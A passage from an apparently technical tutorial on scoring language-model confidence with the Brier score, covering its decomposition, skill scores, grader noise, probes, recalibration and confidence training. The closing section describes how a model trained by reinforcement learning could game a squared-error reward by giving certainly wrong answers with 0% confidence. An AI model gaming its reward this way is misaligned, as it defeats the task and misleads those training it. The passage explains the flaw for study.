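*Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. The gaps here are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.022. ECE uses the same gaps without squaring them, which gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14. Squaring gives more weight to the 0.2 gap at 0.9 confidence, which accounts for 73% of reliability but only 57% of ECE.

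*Resolution* measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy of 0.5. The formula subtracts it because it is good for a model to separate its answers into groups with different accuracies. Here, resolution is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.048. The 40 answers at 0.6 contribute nothing because half of them are right, the same as in the whole set. The 20 answers at 0.2 contribute two thirds of the total, so the model's stated probabilities are most informative when they are low.

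*Uncertainty* is *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.25 here. It depends only on the fraction of answers that are right. The three parts give 0.022 − 0.048 + 0.25 = 0.224, which equals the mean squared error.

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the parts are differences between three Brier scores. The stated probabilities score 0.224. Replacing them with the observed accuracies of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 would lower the score to 0.202, and this improvement of 0.022 is the reliability. Stating 0.5 on every answer would score 0.25, which is the uncertainty. The resolution is 0.048, the amount by which the observed accuracies score lower than that.

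The decomposition is exact only when every answer in a group has the same confidence. If a probe produces values such as 0.8137 and the evaluator sorts them into bins, the three parts generally don't add up to the Brier score, because the score also depends on the spread of confidence within each bin. Using a separate group for every distinct value is worse, because each group then holds one answer and its accuracy is 0 or 1. The whole score then counts as poor reliability, and the model's resolution appears perfect.

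Chance can also create gaps between the stated probability and the share of answers that are right. If the model's answers at 0.9 were right 90% of the time, the share right among 40 of them would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of 20 points is strong evidence of overconfidence. At 0.6 and 0.2 the standard errors are about 8 and 9 points, so gaps of 10 points could easily be luck. The overall score is 0.026 lower, and so better, than the 0.25 from always stating 0.5, but the standard error of that difference is also 0.026. 100 answers are therefore too few to show that the model's stated probabilities score better than a constant 0.5.

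### Baselines and the skill score

A model that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25, because its squared error is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. A score above 0.25 is therefore worse than always stating 50%, which gives no information about which answers are right.

But 0.25 is often too easy to beat. Suppose a program picks one of four options at random on a multiple-choice exam and always states 25%. Its expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. This is better than the example model's 0.224, even though the program states the same confidence for right and wrong answers. In general, a predictor that always states the true accuracy *r* has an expected score of *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0475 at 95%.

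A model would have to know its accuracy on a test, *r*, to state it as its confidence, but *r* is known only after grading. Brier made the same point about the weather. It rained three times in his ten forecasts, so the best constant forecast, 30%, would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. A forecaster who relied on an old record of 20% would have scored 0.44, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. The baseline *r*(1 − *r*) is therefore slightly stricter than any constant a model could have chosen beforehand.

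The *Brier skill score* measures improvement over this baseline:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (*r*(1 − *r*)).

A perfect predictor gets a skill score of 1, one that always states *r* gets 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative score. The 100 answers get 1 − 0.224/0.25 = 0.104. Sicilia and colleagues interpret the skill score as the share of the variance in correctness that the confidence explains, which is about a tenth here. In Murphy's terms, the score is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, so it is positive only if the model gains more by separating answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely than it loses by misstating those likelihoods.

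Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the baseline depends on the results. Suppose a test has only two answers, with 90% and 60% chances of being right. If both turn out right or both wrong, the baseline *r*(1 − *r*) is zero and the skill score is undefined. So only the cases with exactly one right answer count, and in those cases the first answer is the right one with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. The best numbers to state would therefore be 86% and 14%, even though the second answer has a 60% chance of being right. Gneiting and Raftery note that Murphy showed the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. A skill score on a thousand questions is a sensible summary, but anyone who optimizes confidence should use the Brier score itself.

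### Why scores from different tests do not compare

Suppose model A gets 95% of its answers right, with a stated probability of 85% on each. Its Brier score is 0.0475 + 0.01 = 0.0575. Model B gets 60% right, with a stated probability of 60% on each, and its score is 0.24. A's score is about four times lower, and therefore better, even though B is perfectly calibrated and A is underconfident by ten points. The difference comes almost entirely from *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of answers that are right, because this term is small when *p* is close to 1.

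Hoessly found the same effect in simulations based on health survey data. Predictions of osteoporosis, which 7% of the people had, scored about 0.064 even after he made every predicted risk ten percentage points too high. Predictions that gave each person's true probability of smoking scored worse, at 0.168. Smoking was more uncertain because 26% of the people smoked.

Two language models' scores aren't directly comparable even if both models answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery allow direct comparison of scores only when the forecasts concern exactly the same cases, and each model's confidence concerns its own answers. A fair comparison of two ways to obtain confidence applies both to one model's answers, so that both are scored against the same labels.

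The skill score corrects for accuracy, and would give A a negative value and B zero. But two tests with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable the errors are. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predictions with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179. In another, the true probabilities were more concentrated around one half, and predictions equal to the true probabilities scored 0.200. Half the outcomes were positive in both simulations, so the skill scores would be 0.28 for the flawed predictions and 0.20 for the perfect ones.

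*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a falling Brier score on one test doesn't prove better calibration either, because the score also improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. For example, the inflated model described earlier has a better Brier score than the flat one, although only the flat one is calibrated. The score also doesn't show whether the stated probabilities are too high or too low. Hoessly's simulated predictions scored 0.176 both when all of them were ten points too high and when each was randomly ten points too high or too low.

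The direction of the error is easy to report separately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses *calibration bias*, which is accuracy minus average confidence. For the 100 answers this is 0.50 − 0.64 = −0.14, and the minus sign indicates overconfidence. Its size equals the ECE because all three groups are overconfident.

Hoessly also warns that a Brier score of 0 in medicine suggests a mistake rather than a perfect model, because few patients have a risk of exactly 0 or 1. This warning applies less to a language model's finished answer, which is already right or wrong. A predictor that could run a program's tests before stating its confidence might score 0 without any mistake.

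### Squared error, log loss, ECE and AUROC

The main strictly proper alternative to squared error is *log loss*, which is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The table gives four measures for the 100 answers, for the same answers with the confidence in one wrong answer raised from 20% to 99.9%, and for a model that states 50% on all of them.

| Measure | The 100 answers | One wrong answer at 99.9% | Always 50% |
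|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.224 | 0.234 | 0.250 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.664 | 0.730 | 0.693 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.724 | 0.704 | 0.500 |

The single confident error raises log loss so much that the model now does worse than it would by always stating 50%. If the model had stated 100%, its log loss would be infinite. The other three measures hardly change. One answer in a hundred can add at most 0.01 to the Brier score, however confident the model was.

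Which response is right depends on how much harm a confident error does and how seriously one takes the stated number. A wrong answer has a log loss of 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, but that difference in confidence probably isn't meaningful for language models that favor round numbers. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was sometimes wrong when it stated a confidence of 100, so its log loss would be infinite. An evaluator could cap the confidence at 99% or 99.9%, but the result would then depend heavily on the cap.

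Squared error has the opposite weakness, because it penalizes false certainty too lightly. In Hoessly's example, an event has a 10% chance. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, because 25% is further from the truth. Similarly, if a model's answer has a 90% chance of being right, a claim of 100% gets a better expected score than a claim of 75%. Many users would rather have the 75%, which scores better under log loss.

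ECE does not measure discrimination, so the constant 50% scores best in the table. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the result also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins. Positive and negative gaps can cancel within a bin, so wide bins can hide errors that narrower ones would reveal.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it uses only the order of the confidences and doesn't measure whether they are too high or too low. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares several sources of confidence on questions that require combining facts from more than one paragraph. Answer-token probabilities had the highest AUROC, 0.72, but their Brier score and ECE were both 0.36. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly, so stating 63% every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.233. The token probabilities ranked the answers fairly well but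 were far too high, as they usually are after a model reasons.

The Brier score is a good main measure because it responds to both miscalibration and poor separation of right answers from wrong ones, and it stays finite. Reporting either reliability and resolution or ECE and AUROC beside it shows which fault is responsible for a poor score. Where one confident mistake would do serious harm, an evaluator should also report the accuracy of the answers at the highest confidence levels, since none of the bounded measures shows it separately.

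### What the score is worth to a user

The Brier score also has a direct meaning in terms of decisions. Suppose a user acts on an answer when *q* exceeds a threshold *t*, gaining 1 − *t* if the answer is right and losing *t* if it is wrong. Otherwise the user does nothing and gains nothing. The expected gain from acting is

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*.

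Users differ in their thresholds. Once the answer has its label, acting on it brings *a* − *t*. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, only users with *t* below *q* act, and the average payoff is the integral of *a* − *t* from 0 to *q*:

*aq* − *q*²/2 = ½[*a* − (*q* − *a*)²].

The two sides are equal because *a* is 0 or 1, so *a*² = *a*. Averaged over many answers, the payoff is half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. For the 100 answers, the average payoff is (0.5 − 0.224)/2 = 0.138, compared with 0.125 for stating 50% every time and 0.25 for stating 100% on every right answer and 0% on every wrong one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result with payoffs twice as large and uses it as a reward for training.

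This view also explains why the error is squared. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the model states *q* = 0.9. The misstatement changes the decision only for users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, who act when they shouldn't. Their thresholds cover a range of 0.2, and their expected losses rise from 0 to 0.2, with an average of 0.1. The average loss over all users is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is half of (*q* − *p*)². Doubling the misstatement doubles both the number of users misled and their average loss, so it quadruples the harm.

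An average over all users can hide losses for some of them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* defines the payoff at a single threshold *t* as the share of questions on which the user acts × (accuracy on those questions − *t*). A user with a threshold of 0.5 would act on the 80 answers at 0.9 and 0.6, of which 60% are right, and would gain 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.08 per question. A user with a threshold of 0.75 would act only on the 40 answers at 0.9, of which 70% are right, for a payoff of 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.02. This user would do better to ignore the model, even though its skill score is positive.

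Other proper scores weight the thresholds differently. Gneiting and Raftery, following earlier work by Mark Schervish, show that squared error weights all thresholds equally, whereas log loss gives each threshold a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. The choice between the two scores therefore depends on which users matter more. Log loss suits those who act only when they are almost sure the answer is right, or who act unless they are almost sure it is wrong.

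The stakes can also vary with the threshold. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies tests that award 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering is again worthwhile when *p* is at least *t*, but a wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) average these payoffs over all thresholds, which gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. A right answer therefore gains at most 1 point, but the loss from a wrong one has no limit. Their score is also proper. However, it gives the 100 answers 0.140 and a constant 50% 0.153. It ranks the constant 50% higher because of the 12 wrong answers at 90% confidence, whereas squared error and log loss both rank it lower. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies this score to AI agents, traces large negative results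 to near-certain confidence in failed attempts.

For a known application, the most relevant measure is the payoff at its users' threshold. The Brier score is more useful when an evaluator doesn't know who will use the model or how much harm errors will cause them.

### When the grader is wrong

So far the label has been correct. Suppose instead that a grader flips a fraction *e* of the labels at random, marking some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. The probability that an answer gets the label 1 is then

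*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*,

and this is the number that minimizes the expected squared error. If *e* is 0.05, a true 0.90 becomes 0.86, while a true 0.10 becomes 0.14. The scoring rule is still proper, but what it now rewards is an accurate prediction of the grader's mark. A predictor trained on such labels would learn to state 0.86.

A calibrated model will therefore look overconfident at the top of the scale. If 5% of the labels were flipped, a model that was certain of its answers and always right would have only 95% of them labeled 1. But flipped labels would explain only about 2 of the 20 points of the gap in the example, because the observed accuracy of 70% at 0.9 confidence would correspond to a true accuracy of (0.70 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 72%.

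Grading errors worsen the overall score more than they worsen calibration. With perfect grading, a calibrated confidence of 0.90 has an expected squared error of 0.09. With 5% of labels flipped, the expected error is 0.122, but only 0.0016 of that comes from the gap between the stated 0.90 and the measured accuracy of 0.86. Log loss is more sensitive to grading errors. A model that is always right and always states 99.9% would get a log loss of about 0.35 from the flipped labels alone, compared with a squared error of 0.05. On a test with unreliable labels, a few grading errors could dominate a comparison by log loss.

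Real graders rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. If a grader rejects a share *u* of right answers and accepts a share *v* of wrong ones, the report with the lowest expected squared error is *v* + (1 − *u* − *v*)*p*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. A strict grader that rejects a tenth of right answers, perhaps because of their wording, and never accepts a wrong one lowers the best report from 0.90 to 0.81, so a calibrated model looks overconfident. A lenient grader that accepts a tenth of wrong answers and never rejects a right one raises the best report from 0.90 to 0.91 and from 0.20 to 0.28, which makes a calibrated model look underconfident.

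The choice of grader therefore matters, especially for open-ended answers. Some tasks can be graded mechanically. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list matching the reference answer in question answering, running tests on code, and verifying the final result in mathematics. Damani and colleagues used exact text matching for their factual questions and a program that compares expressions for their mathematics problems. Exact matching is consistent and takes little compute, but it can reject a correct paraphrase. A program can pass its tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover.

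Longer answers usually need a person or another language model as the judge. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues describe judgments of correctness as noisy in open-ended tasks such as clinical decisions. When the judge is a model, the greatest danger is that it shares the answerer's mistakes. If both have learned the same misconception, the judge will accept the wrong answers that the answerer states with high confidence. The formula for random flips doesn't cover these correlated errors, and the Brier score will look better than it should. Kadavath and colleagues found that models are worse at judging their own answers, which is a good reason not to let a model grade itself.

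An evaluator can estimate the grading error rate by having two people grade a sample of the answers independently, without seeing the model's confidence. If each flips 5% of the labels at random, they will disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the answers. Both graders can also make the same mistake and agree, so the sample should include difficult answers that an expert has checked closely.

A yes-or-no label also discards information when an answer is partly right. Squared error works unchanged with marks between 0 and 1. If *s* is the mark, the expected value of (*q* − *s*)² is lowest when *q* equals the expected mark. But *q* is then no longer the probability of being right, since 0.5 could mean either an even chance of full marks or zero, or a certain half mark. If the user needs to know whether the answer is good enough to act on, the evaluator should set a pass mark and tell the model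 what it is before asking for its confidence.

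## Fitting a predictor of correctness by regression

The property that makes squared error a proper score also lets a researcher estimate the success probability *p* from graded answers. The researcher finds the function *f* that minimizes the average of (*f*(*x*) − *a*)², where *x* is an input such as the model's activations and *a* is the answer's label, either 0 or 1. The fitted values usually lie between 0 and 1, and under the right conditions they are probabilities.

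### Why fitting 0s and 1s gives a probability

Suppose ten answers have identical inputs and seven of them are right. The function must give all ten the same value *c*, so their total squared error is 7(1 − *c*)² + 3*c*². Its derivative, 20*c* − 14, is zero at *c* = 0.7, which is the share of right answers.

The same reasoning works when the inputs vary. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that an answer with inputs *x* is right. Averaging the earlier formula for a single answer over all answers gives

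E[(*f*(*x*) − *a*)²] = E[(*f*(*x*) − *p*(*x*))²] + E[*p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))].

The last term does not depend on *f*, so the best function is *p*(*x*). This is the *conditional mean* of *a* given *x*, which equals the probability that *a* is 1 because *a* is either 0 or 1. Nobody observes *p*(*x*), but minimizing the expected squared error against the labels also minimizes the average squared distance from *p*(*x*).

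The meaning of *p*(*x*) depends on the inputs. If *x* is only the stated confidence, *p*(*x*) is the share of right answers at each level. The regression can then correct the stated confidences, but it cannot separate two answers with the same stated confidence. Using the model's activations as inputs might separate them. But if the activations look the same when the model repeats a misconception as when it recalls a fact, the regression will give both answers the same probability, however much data it has.

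With real data, *f* comes close to *p*(*x*) only if there are enough labels. The language model Qwen3-14B has 5,120 activations at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer has 5,120 weights. With fewer graded answers than weights, the probe can usually match every label exactly, including those for lucky guesses, so it outputs only 0s and 1s on those answers. The usual remedy is *regularization*, a penalty on large weights.

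The function must also be flexible enough to match the shape of *p*(*x*). A straight line fitted to a curved relationship is the closest line on average, but it may be too high in some places and too low in others.

Finally, the same inputs must imply the same chance of being right on the new questions as on the old ones. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen3-14B's answers on the trivia set TriviaQA, where the model was right 73% of the time. They applied the probe unchanged to mathematics problems, where the model was right 94% of the time. The probe still ranked the answers well (AUROC 0.86), but its probabilities were far too low (ECE 0.40).

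### The procedure

The steps are much the same whether the inputs are stated confidences or activations.

1. Collect questions with reliable reference answers, and set whole topics aside for the final test. Yax and colleagues split their questions this way. A random split would leave similar questions on both sides and make the predictor look more general than it is.
2. Sample the model's answers, with the same prompt and settings that users will have. Xi and colleagues chose a new probe when they raised the sampling temperature, because temperature changes the activations.
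3. Grade the answers, and have people check a sample of the grades.
4. Record the inputs. For activations, this means choosing a layer of the network and a position in the text.
5. Fit *f* on one set of questions, and use a second set to choose settings such as the layer and the strength of the regularization. All the answers to a question must go in the same set, or the predictor can memorize which questions the model gets right.
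6. Compute the Brier score, ECE and AUROC on the topics set aside, and compare the Brier score with that of a constant prediction.

Step 4 leaves open which token position and layer to use. Xi and colleagues tried seven positions and chose the last token before the answer, when the model has finished reasoning but has not yet written its conclusion. They also compared all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B. The best layers were about 60% of the way through the network, and probes on layers near the output did worse on unfamiliar question sets.

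The resulting probe was much better than the model's stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.081 for the probe and 0.184 for the stated numbers, while a constant prediction of 73% would have scored about 0.20. On three other sets of factual questions, the probe's ECE was between 0.01 and 0.08, and that of the stated confidence was between 0.44 and 0.66. (The probe was a logistic regression, fitted with log loss instead of squared error.)

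The probe was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were to the same question. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.95 over all answers but 0.74 when the researchers compared only answers to the same question. On the other three sets, the same-question AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.70. So most of the probe's performance comes from identifying which questions the model can answer. When the researchers used it to pick the best of several answers, it did about as well as a majority vote.

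### One label per question or several

Instead of grading one answer per question, a researcher can sample *k* answers and use the share that are right as the target. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define calibration this way for a model that predicts its success before answering. They apply a proper score to the stated probability and the average accuracy over repeated samples. With squared error, the expected score for a question with success probability *p* is

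(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*.

The best *q* is *p* for any *k*, so both targets lead to the same function and differ only in their noise. If *p* is 0.7, the second term is 0.21 with one answer and 0.021 with ten. On multiple-choice questions, the target can be the model's probability for the correct option, which Yax and colleagues use. This removes the noise altogether, because the share of correct answers would approach that probability with unlimited samples.

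The two targets are equivalent only if the inputs describe the question and not the answer. A regression on shares would learn to give the same probability to right and wrong answers to the same question, so a predictor of retrospective confidence must be fitted to the label of each particular answer.

When there are plenty of questions, it is also better to use a fixed budget on new questions than on repeated answers. Ten answers to one question give a good estimate for that question but little information about how success varies between questions, while one answer to each of ten questions gives information about both. Repeats make more sense when good reference answers are scarce. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needed only 2,000 questions with one graded answer each to train a model's stated confidence. SaySelf, an earlier method used for comparison, took 100 answers to each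 of 90,000 questions, and its average ECE was higher than ConfTuner's on all three models tested.

### Recalibrating stated confidence

The simplest regression has the stated confidence as its only input. In the earlier example of 100 graded answers, the model's average confidence is 0.64 and its accuracy is 0.50. The variance of the confidence is 0.0664 and its covariance with the labels is 0.056, so the least-squares line has

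slope = 0.056 / 0.0664 = 0.843,
intercept = 0.50 − 0.843 × 0.64 = −0.040.

The table compares this line with two alternatives, a sigmoid curve and an isotonic fit. The Brier score of the original numbers is 0.224.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Line | Sigmoid | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no answers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
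| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0 | no answers | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.202 |

The line removes nearly all the error that any relabeling of the three levels could remove. Most of the gain comes from lowering the average, since subtracting 0.14 from every number would give a score of 0.204. The slope has a standard error of about 0.18, so we can't tell from 100 answers whether it differs from 1. These scores are slightly too low because they come from the same answers used to fit the line. On new answers of the same kind, the line would typically score about 0.21.

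The line maps a stated confidence of 0 to −0.04, and anything below about 5% to a negative number, which cannot be a probability. One remedy is *clipping*, which replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. This never increases the squared error, because the label is always 0 or 1. But it turns "very unlikely" into certainty that the answer is wrong, so the log loss is infinite if the answer is right. Clipping to 0.01 and 0.99 instead avoids this, though those limits are arbitrary.

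A *sigmoid* output avoids the problem by bending the line into an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

*f*(*q*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*α* + *βq*)).

Fitting the logistic curve to the 100 answers by log loss gives *α* = −2.57 and *β* = 3.95. A stated confidence of 0% then becomes 7%, and one of 100% becomes 80%. This method, called Platt scaling, needs only two parameters, like the line, and is the natural choice when there are few labels.

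*Isotonic regression* assumes only that higher stated confidence never means a lower chance of being right. Among all functions that never decrease, it finds the one with the lowest squared error. Here the share of right answers already rises with confidence, so the fit reproduces the shares exactly. If the answers at 0.9 had been right less often than those at 0.6, it would have merged the two groups and given both their joint accuracy. This flexibility requires more data. For example, the fitted value of 0.10 at the bottom of the scale is based on two right answers.

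These methods cannot reverse the order of two answers, so they hardly affect AUROC. They also depend on the questions used for the fit. Xi and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA and applied the result to three other sets of factual questions.

| Method | ECE on TriviaQA | Average ECE on the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.29 |
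| Isotonic | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The isotonic fit was nearly perfect on TriviaQA but removed only half the error on the other sets. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% to 44% of those in the other sets, so the same stated confidence went with a quite different chance of being right. The average Brier score on the other sets was 0.24, while stating each set's actual accuracy for every question would have scored about 0.17.

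### Squared error or cross-entropy

Most researchers who fit predictors of correctness use *cross-entropy*, another name for log loss. Like squared error, its expected value is lowest when *f*(*x*) = *p*(*x*), so the two losses lead to the same predictor with enough data and a flexible enough function. The predictors can differ when the data are limited or the function cannot match *p*(*x*), because cross-entropy gives more weight than squared error to errors near 0 and 1.

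The losses also differ in how fast a predictor learns from its mistakes. Training changes a predictor in proportion to the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as the predictor's raw output changes. If a sigmoid turns the raw output into a probability *q*, the gradients are

squared error: 2(*q* − *a*) · *q*(1 − *q*),
cross-entropy: *q* − *a*.

Suppose the predictor gives 0.99 to a wrong answer. The gradient under squared error is 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. Under cross-entropy it is 0.99, about fifty times larger. The squared-error gradient is small because it includes the factor *q*(1 − *q*), here 0.99 × 0.01, which is the slope of the sigmoid and is almost zero when *q* is near 0 or 1. So a predictor that combines squared error with a sigmoid and starts out badly overconfident learns very little from its worst errors. Plain linear regression doesn't have this problem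 because it has no sigmoid.

Learning slowly from confident errors helps when the grader has made the mistake. If a correct answer is labeled 0 and the predictor gives it a high probability of being correct, cross-entropy pulls the predictor strongly toward the wrong label, while squared error barely changes it. With a linear probe, cross-entropy has another advantage, because its error surface has a single lowest point that a computer can find reliably. Squared error with a sigmoid can have several low points.

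Damani and colleagues compared cross-entropy with squared error. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, rewarding only right answers. They then trained two copies of the base model as *classifiers*, one with each loss, which read the question, the reasoning and the answer and output a probability that the answer is right. A third predictor was a linear probe on the answering model's last layer. They ran the experiment on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and again on mathematics problems. The table gives the Brier scores.

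| Predictor | HotpotQA | Other sets, after HotpotQA | Mathematics | Other sets, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, cross-entropy | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Classifier, squared error | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Linear probe | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The choice of loss made no difference on the kind of question used for training. On other kinds, cross-entropy was better after training on HotpotQA and squared error was better after training on mathematics, so these results give no general reason to prefer either loss. Changing the kind of question mattered much more, since every score on the other kinds was worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

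The probe's 0.38 is not evidence about squared error, because Damani and colleagues fitted the probe with cross-entropy. The probe may also have done worse because it was on the last layer, given what Xi and colleagues found about layers near the output. The other sets were also more varied than theirs and included mathematics and graduate-level science as well as trivia.

### Training the model to write the number

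A separate predictor is no help to a user who sees only the model's text. Squared error can also train the written number itself, but a number is made of tokens, and a training method has to adjust the probabilities of those tokens. Li and colleagues solve this with a *tokenized Brier score*. The model answers a question and is about to write a confidence from 0 to 100. Let *w*ᵢ be the probability that it writes the number *i*. The loss is

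Σ *w*ᵢ (*i*/100 − *a*)²,

which is the average squared error over all the numbers the model might write. They prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to *p*.

The loss equals (*m* − *a*)² + *v*, where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the numbers the model might write, after each number is divided by 100. The first term is the squared error of the mean, and the second penalizes spread. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that always writes 70 has an expected loss of 0.21. A model that writes 60 half the time and 80 half the time has the same mean, but its variance of 0.01 raises the expected loss to 0.22.

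Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. Average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral 8B, and only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. Average AUROC rose to between 0.67 and 0.69 for all three, so the confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. It lowered accuracy somewhat, for example by three points on HotpotQA and four on StrategyQA for Llama.

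The choice of training questions again made a large difference. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 after training on school mathematics and 0.04 after training on HotpotQA itself. Asking for the confidence before the answer raised the average ECE from 0.11 to 0.18, as one would expect if the answer contains useful evidence.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the whole model needed retraining. They left Llama unchanged and trained only a new linear layer on its final activations. When this layer started from the model's own weights, its average ECE was 0.13, not much worse than 0.11. Much of the information was therefore already in the activations. A trained Llama also assessed GPT-4o's answers better than GPT-4o did, with an average ECE of 0.10 against 0.16.

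In September 2026, Xi and colleagues published a method that takes the information from the activations more directly. It is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from text that it wrote itself. The reasoning model answers each TriviaQA question 20 times, and the probe gives every answer a probability. A program replaces the confidence stated in the text, including in the reasoning, with the probe's number. Another model then discards texts whose tone no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. The researchers train the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining texts. The trained model states its confidence in the ordinary way, without the probe.

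For Qwen3-14B, ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.02 on TriviaQA and from 0.54 to 0.11 on the other three sets. Training on the same texts with their original numbers left ECE at 0.52 on those three sets, so the gain came from the probe's numbers. Assigning every answer to a question the average of their probe scores worked slightly better. This fits the finding that the probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer.

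Xi and colleagues also tried overwriting the confidence with the model's actual accuracy on each question over its repeated samples. With ten samples, this estimate of the success probability had a typical error of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the average probe score, but it produced a worse model, with an ECE of 0.23 on the other sets. Their explanation is that the probe's score depends only on what the activations contain, so the new model can learn to reproduce it from the question. Actual accuracy also varies for reasons that the activations don't reflect, and the new model can only memorize that variation.

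The loss probably adds to the problem. Self-distillation trains on text with cross-entropy on each token, which is minimized when the model writes each number as often as it appears in similar training texts. If the targets for a group of similar-looking questions are half 0 and half 100, the trained model will tend to write 0 half the time and 100 half the time. Squared error would lead it to write 50. Xi and colleagues found this kind of scatter on multiple-choice questions. When they repeated a prompt, the confidence of the model trained on actual accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with 9 for the model trained on the probe's numbers.

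They also trained Qwen3-14B with the tokenized Brier score, which allows a direct comparison on the three unfamiliar sets.

| Training | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.468 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Tokenized Brier score | 0.136 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Self-distillation, one score per answer | 0.147 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Self-distillation, average score per question | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

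The model trained on squared error had the best Brier score and AUROC, and the self-distilled models were better calibrated. The differences are small, and the researchers trained only one model with the tokenized Brier score. That method has a clearer drawback, because it adjusts only the final number. When the model also mentioned a confidence in its reasoning, that confidence differed from the final number by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for self-distillation. In a typical mismatch, the reasoning gave "around 60%" and the final number was 20.

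Self-distillation did not fix overconfidence in answers that the model consistently got wrong. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B the same multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. On the questions where it chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average confidence was 67%, and the model trained on the probe's numbers stated 69%, although both were well calibrated over the whole test. The activations for these questions apparently resemble those for questions the model gets right, so a regression on them can only return the average success rate across both kinds of question.

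## Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

In the training methods described so far, a grader labels the answers before training starts, so the model can improve its score only by stating better probabilities. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes new answers throughout training. A grader gives each response a number called the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes responses with high rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on squared error, the model can also increase its reward by changing its answers. For example, it can write an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which gives a squared error of 0.

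Proper scores don't prevent this, because the theory assumes that the forecaster doesn't influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. When the assumption fails, a strictly proper score can reward forecasters for manipulating the world, as Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*.

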